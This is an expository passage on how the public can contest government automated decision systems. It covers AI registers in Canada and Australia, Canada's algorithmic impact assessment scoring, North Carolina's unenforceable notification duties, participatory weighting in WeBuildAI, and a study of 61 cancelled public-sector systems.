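A tribunal can pick a lead case only from the appeals it receives, and few people appeal against software they have never heard of. Some governments therefore publish lists of their systems, require agencies to assess a system before launching it, or invite the public to help design it. A claimants' union can use these mechanisms to object to a rule or a goal without first finding a mistake in anyone's file.

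### Public registers

A register is a public list of the systems a government uses, usually with a short description of each. Officials decide what goes into it, but anyone can take an entry to a reporter, a lawyer or an MP. Publishing an entry doesn't change any rules, so a register is useful only if it describes the systems people might want to dispute in enough detail for them to do so.

The Government of Canada published its first federal AI register on 28 November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and 21% use personal information. The entries mostly describe what a tool can do and how much time it should save. They rarely describe how staff learn to use the tool or how it might go wrong.

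The entries use the same format for important and minor systems. One assistant answers public servants' questions about travel expenses, according to the OECD. Another system helps the border agency flag high-risk travellers and goods, using 28 banks of personal data. Das and colleagues could not tell from its entry whether officers may ignore a flag or must act on it. A group challenging the agency's rule for searching people would need to know whether flags are binding.

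Chinook, probably Canada's most disputed system, does not appear in the register under its own name. Immigration officers have used it since 2018 to condense visa applications into short summaries. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), lawyers complained that refusals had become generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence applicants had submitted. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI. The department may be right, but then a register of AI is the wrong list for people who want to know how the government decides, because it leaves out systems that are not AI, such as Robodebt's averaging.

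Canadian officials compiled this early version from existing material, such as impact assessments, information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Outsiders had already done similar work. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported in April 2024 that Joanna Redden, a professor at Western University, had spent two years compiling a list of 303 automated tools. In Britain, Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) opened with 41 tools and had 55 by that October. So outsiders can compile at least a partial register even if a government declines to publish one. But few campaign groups can spare two years for this work, and Redden often could not find out why an agency had introduced a tool or whether it was still in use.

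Australia relies on a general duty to publish information about how agencies make decisions. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, describes a search of the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they automate decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it.

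Only four of the 23 agencies permitted to automate disclosed doing so, but this does not prove widespread secrecy, because some agencies may not have used their permission. The commissioner's staff did not ask the agencies whether they automated anything. They found outside evidence of undisclosed automation at only two, so four of the six known or likely users had disclosed it. Nobody could tell from the websites what the other 17 did, which is a problem even if most of them automate nothing.

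Australian law also gives the duty some force. An agency may not disadvantage a person by applying an unpublished rule if she could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had she known the rule. For example, someone who had known that the government would average her income might have kept her payslips. A claimant could use this protection in her own case, which would give the agency a reason to publish the rule.

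### Canada's mandatory impact assessment

A rule is easiest to change before anyone has built software around it, and an impact assessment makes an agency consider possible harms at that stage. Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that Canada has required one for automated decisions since April 2019, and that bodies as different as the federal police and the veterans' department have completed one.

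Only the department that wants the system can start the assessment, which is a questionnaire. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the procedure:

1. At the beginning of the design phase, the department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how it will reduce the risk, worth up to 77.
2. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 points, it takes 15% off its risk score.
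3. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels require more safeguards.
4. The department repeats the assessment before launch and publishes the final version.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels. The deduction can remove this requirement. For example, a system that scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, is at the third level. With the deduction it scores 76.5, or 45%, and falls to the second level, where the software may decide alone.

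Consultation accounts for only ten of the 77 points for reducing risk. A department needs 62 points to earn the deduction and can get 67 without consulting anyone, so the scoring gives it little reason to ask claimants what they think. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should pick the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer when the question is about risk.

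The assessment can still lead a department to change a rule. Staff have to explain why they want to automate and consult their lawyers before development begins. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires them to update the assessment when a system's scope changes. A similar duty might have helped when HMRC's travel match grew to cover five years, though HMRC had not noticed the change and might have overlooked the duty too. The questionnaire covers the risks of automating a decision but has no section on whether the programme's goal is good.

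There is little evidence on compliance. In April 2024 the government had published 18 assessments, while Redden's list had 303 tools. A later count, which Das and colleagues cite in their study of the register, found published assessments for only 4% of those tools. Neither comparison gives a compliance rate, because nobody has published how many of the 303 tools the directive covers. The Treasury Board told reporters that the directive covers only uses with a direct impact on people or businesses, and Redden's list includes software that tracks invasive insects.

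Even a completed impact assessment can omit some harms because the form has no place for them. Canada's immigration department assessed software that sorts visa applications from abroad, and published the result with a review by the National Research Council. Das and colleagues compared those documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants could not see the criteria, so they tried to guess them by comparing their results with other people's. They also described the strain of waiting, which the assessment largely missed. For example, a student whose visa arrives in November can lose a university place that began in September.

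A spokesperson for the department said in 2024 that its automated systems cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal, CTV News reported. That is an important safeguard, but it does not help applicants who object to the order in which officers read the files. People who post on Reddit are probably more frustrated than the average applicant, and they cannot tell whether software caused a delay. Their posts can reveal a kind of harm, but not how common it is. Most of these applicants cannot vote in Canada, so it is more important that officials hear from them in some other way.

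Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that information about a system is useful if it bears on people's lives and they can act on it. One of their examples is Turkopticon, a website where people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk warn each other about bad clients, whom they can then avoid. Visa applicants share information in much the same way, but they can't switch to another visa office.

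### Duties that nobody outside can enforce

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, ask who can use each policy on government AI in practice. They read 49 documents from 19 American states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of that state's AI council. For each policy, they asked who is affected, what harm the state tracks, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the problem.

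North Carolina's agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and notify people whom AI may affect. But the policy that imposes these duties also states that it creates no enforceable rights. If an agency fails to notify a claimant, its superiors can reprimand it, but the policy gives her no remedy. She can still appeal against a benefits decision under older law, but if she does not know that AI was involved, she has little reason to question it.

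The state's AI plan of July 2026 contains 25 recommendations, each with a deadline and a responsible office. It includes a way for the public to give feedback by December 2026 and disclosure of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027, but both are advisory. Gaikwad and colleagues found no rule in force that gives a person a specific right to challenge the state's use of AI. They explain this partly by the limits of a governor's power. A governor can order agencies to make inventories, but an enforceable right generally needs legislation. Two bills with enforcement provisions have been stuck in committee since 2025.

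Something similar happened in the federal government, which has required inventories since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people and let them opt out, but its replacement removed both a year later. The inventories survived, perhaps because they take agencies little work and give nobody a reason to demand anything. Rights are harder to remove when they are written into statute, though they also take longer to create.

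Gaikwad and colleagues worry that legislators who see a register and a published plan may think they have dealt with the problem. The register would then weaken the dispute it was supposed to inform. They present this as a risk to test, not as something that has happened, and they interviewed no residents. North Carolina will soon provide some evidence, when officials decide whether its feedback office will have authority to make corrections or will only receive messages.

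### Letting people choose the weights

Nouws (2026) points out in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* that automation moves discretion from front-line staff to the people who design the software. A group that wants to influence many decisions at once therefore has good reason to be involved in the design. Kars Alfrink and his co-authors developed an approach called "contestable by design", in which people can intervene throughout a system's life. Their 2023 framework, drawn from earlier research, includes explanations, human review, tools for outside scrutiny and development methods that allow for disagreement.

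Alfrink and his co-authors then made a video of an imaginary city camera car that residents could dispute, and discussed it with 17 civil servants. The civil servants doubted that participants would represent the city, and thought that any new channel would have to fit in with elected bodies and that the city lacked the staff to run it. These warnings are sensible, but a video cannot show whether residents with such a channel would get a rule changed.

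The clearest test of letting people set a system's priorities is *WeBuildAI* (2019), in which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with an American charity that sends surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but sending it further may help a poorer neighbourhood. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. The system then used these models to cast votes on where each donation should go.

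The voting works roughly like this. Suppose five models rank three food pantries, and a pantry gets two points for a first place and one for a second. (The rankings are invented.)

| Pantry | Three models rank it | Two models rank it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | First | Third | 6 |
| Poor | Second | First | 7 |
| Large | Third | Second | 2 |

The pantry in the poor area wins, although most of the models rank the near one higher. The near one would win if only first places counted. Somebody still has to choose the voting rule, and that choice can decide the result.

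By the researchers' measures, the new algorithm made both the process and the distribution of food fairer. The exercise also exposed inconsistencies in the charity's earlier decisions. Participants were arguing about a goal when they decided how much weight to give a short journey against a poor neighbourhood's need. Parents could do the same with New York's school assignments. But a charity giving away food faces less opposition than an agency that cuts benefits, and Lee's participants had an unusual amount of help. They also had to be invited, and whoever invites them can decide which choices to leave out.

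Many public bodies invite comments but keep the decision. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients, for instance, opposed a fraud-scoring model before the city tested it, but could only advise. In a proposition attached to his dissertation, Nouws suggests that calls for AI ethics give politicians a chance to stifle political debate about AI. He offers this for debate rather than as a finding. It would be true of a government that held a workshop on fairness instead of a vote on whether to build the system.

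### Sixty-one cancelled systems

If these mechanisms fail, opponents can still try to get a system stopped. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They found 61 systems, wrote a short account of each and recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to the decision. They also studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

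| Factor in the cancellation | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| The government doubted that it worked | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| The government was concerned about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical official review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
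| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |

One system can appear in several rows, and the counts add up to 147. Legal action or criticism from outside government must have played a part in at least 26 cases (43%) and could have played a part in all of them, depending on how much the civil society, media and legal cases overlap.

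In nine of the 19 cases counted as legal action, city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing. Only the other ten involved a legal challenge. Eight of those challenges succeeded, one was undecided, and in the last the government stopped the system before a court reviewed it.

Half of the systems, 31, were already in use when governments stopped them. Michigan used software called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to look for fraud in unemployment benefits, and wrongly accused thousands of people. Some went bankrupt or lost their homes. The state stopped using MiDAS for fraud assessments under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit, and in 2017 the legislature required that people make these assessments. This changed an important rule but kept the goal of catching fraud.

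In other places the dispute came early enough to prevent such harm. After hearing objections, New Zealand's social development minister dropped a plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse. Baden-Württemberg tested crime-forecasting software for four years, asked outside researchers to review it and then gave it up. Redden and colleagues regard such caution as good practice and point out that 30 of the 61 systems never got beyond a pilot. But 18 of those 30 cases were bans or moratoriums, and some of the police forces concerned may never have had the technology.

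The study cannot show how often governments cancel automated systems, because nobody had counted how many they started. The 61 cancellations would be about 10% of 600 systems, but about 1% of 6,000. The count of 61 is uncertain too, because an agency can drop a tool without telling anyone. The method also favours cases with critics, since campaigners and journalists are more likely to know about them. Plainfield's forgotten crime forecasts, for example, would have been hard to find this way. The shares for protest and media coverage are therefore probably too high for cancellations in general.

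Even so, the most common factor was doubt about whether the system worked. A government that stops using software because it performs badly has not conceded anything about the goal, and may buy a better version. Baden-Württemberg later passed a law allowing police to use other data-analysis software. As AI improves, opponents will be less able to rely on poor performance and will need to win more arguments about what the state should do.

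### Whether more procedure helps insiders

Every mechanism in this section takes time, and people who already have influence may use them best. In North Carolina, one council member reported hearing more from vendors than from constituents, and another noted that no community representatives or activists had taken part. A software company can send someone to every consultation a state adds, while a parent who works nights may not get to any.

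Boston's school bus plan is the hardest case for supporters of participation. School officials used an algorithm to plan routes and pick-up times that would treat neighbourhoods more equally. They had not consulted families from the start, and many parents protested that the new times would disrupt their lives. The officials withdrew the plan and began working on schedules with parents. If the families with the most convenient times were also the best at protesting, the protest protected an unfair arrangement. Consulting everyone earlier might have produced a fair plan that survived, or it might only have given the same families more time to organise.

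Delay can harm people even when nobody abuses the procedure. Suppose new software would spare 500 families a month from a late payment, and an assessment holds it up for three months, causing 1,500 late payments. If a bad rule in the software would cause 20,000 late payments before anyone noticed, the assessment is worth the delay only if it has more than a 7.5% chance of catching the rule (1,500 divided by 20,000). These numbers are invented, but the calculation supports a thorough assessment for a system that can stop thousands of payments and a minimal one for a travel-expenses assistant.

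Governments can reduce the burden and still leave room for public dispute. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024), on trials of an assessment of how algorithms affect fundamental rights, recommends finding ways to streamline the work when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Residents could then concentrate on one assessment instead of following 20. A register takes staff time but does not otherwise delay anyone's payment. The objection is strongest against open meetings, which favor people who can attend, and a city could answer part of it by paying claimants to take part or choosing participants by lot.

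The complaint that ordinary people cannot start most of these procedures is harder to answer. They can appeal against a decision about themselves, but they generally need an invitation from officials or the support of elected politicians to reopen a goal.

| Mechanism | Who can start it | Dispute over a case | Dispute over a rule | Dispute over a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Government, or outsiders with a lot of time | Can alert a person that software was involved | Provides evidence, if the entry describes the rule | Provides a little evidence |
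| Impact assessment | The agency | No | Yes, if the agency acts on it | Rarely |
| Advisory participation | Usually the agency | No | Can recommend a change | Can recommend a change |
| Participants set the weights | Whoever controls the system | No | Yes | Yes, among the aims on offer |
| Individual appeal | The person affected | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Lawsuit against the rule | People or groups whom the law allows to sue | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
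| Cancellation or ban | Agency, court, council or legislature | Rarely | Yes, by ending the system | Only if the policy changes too |
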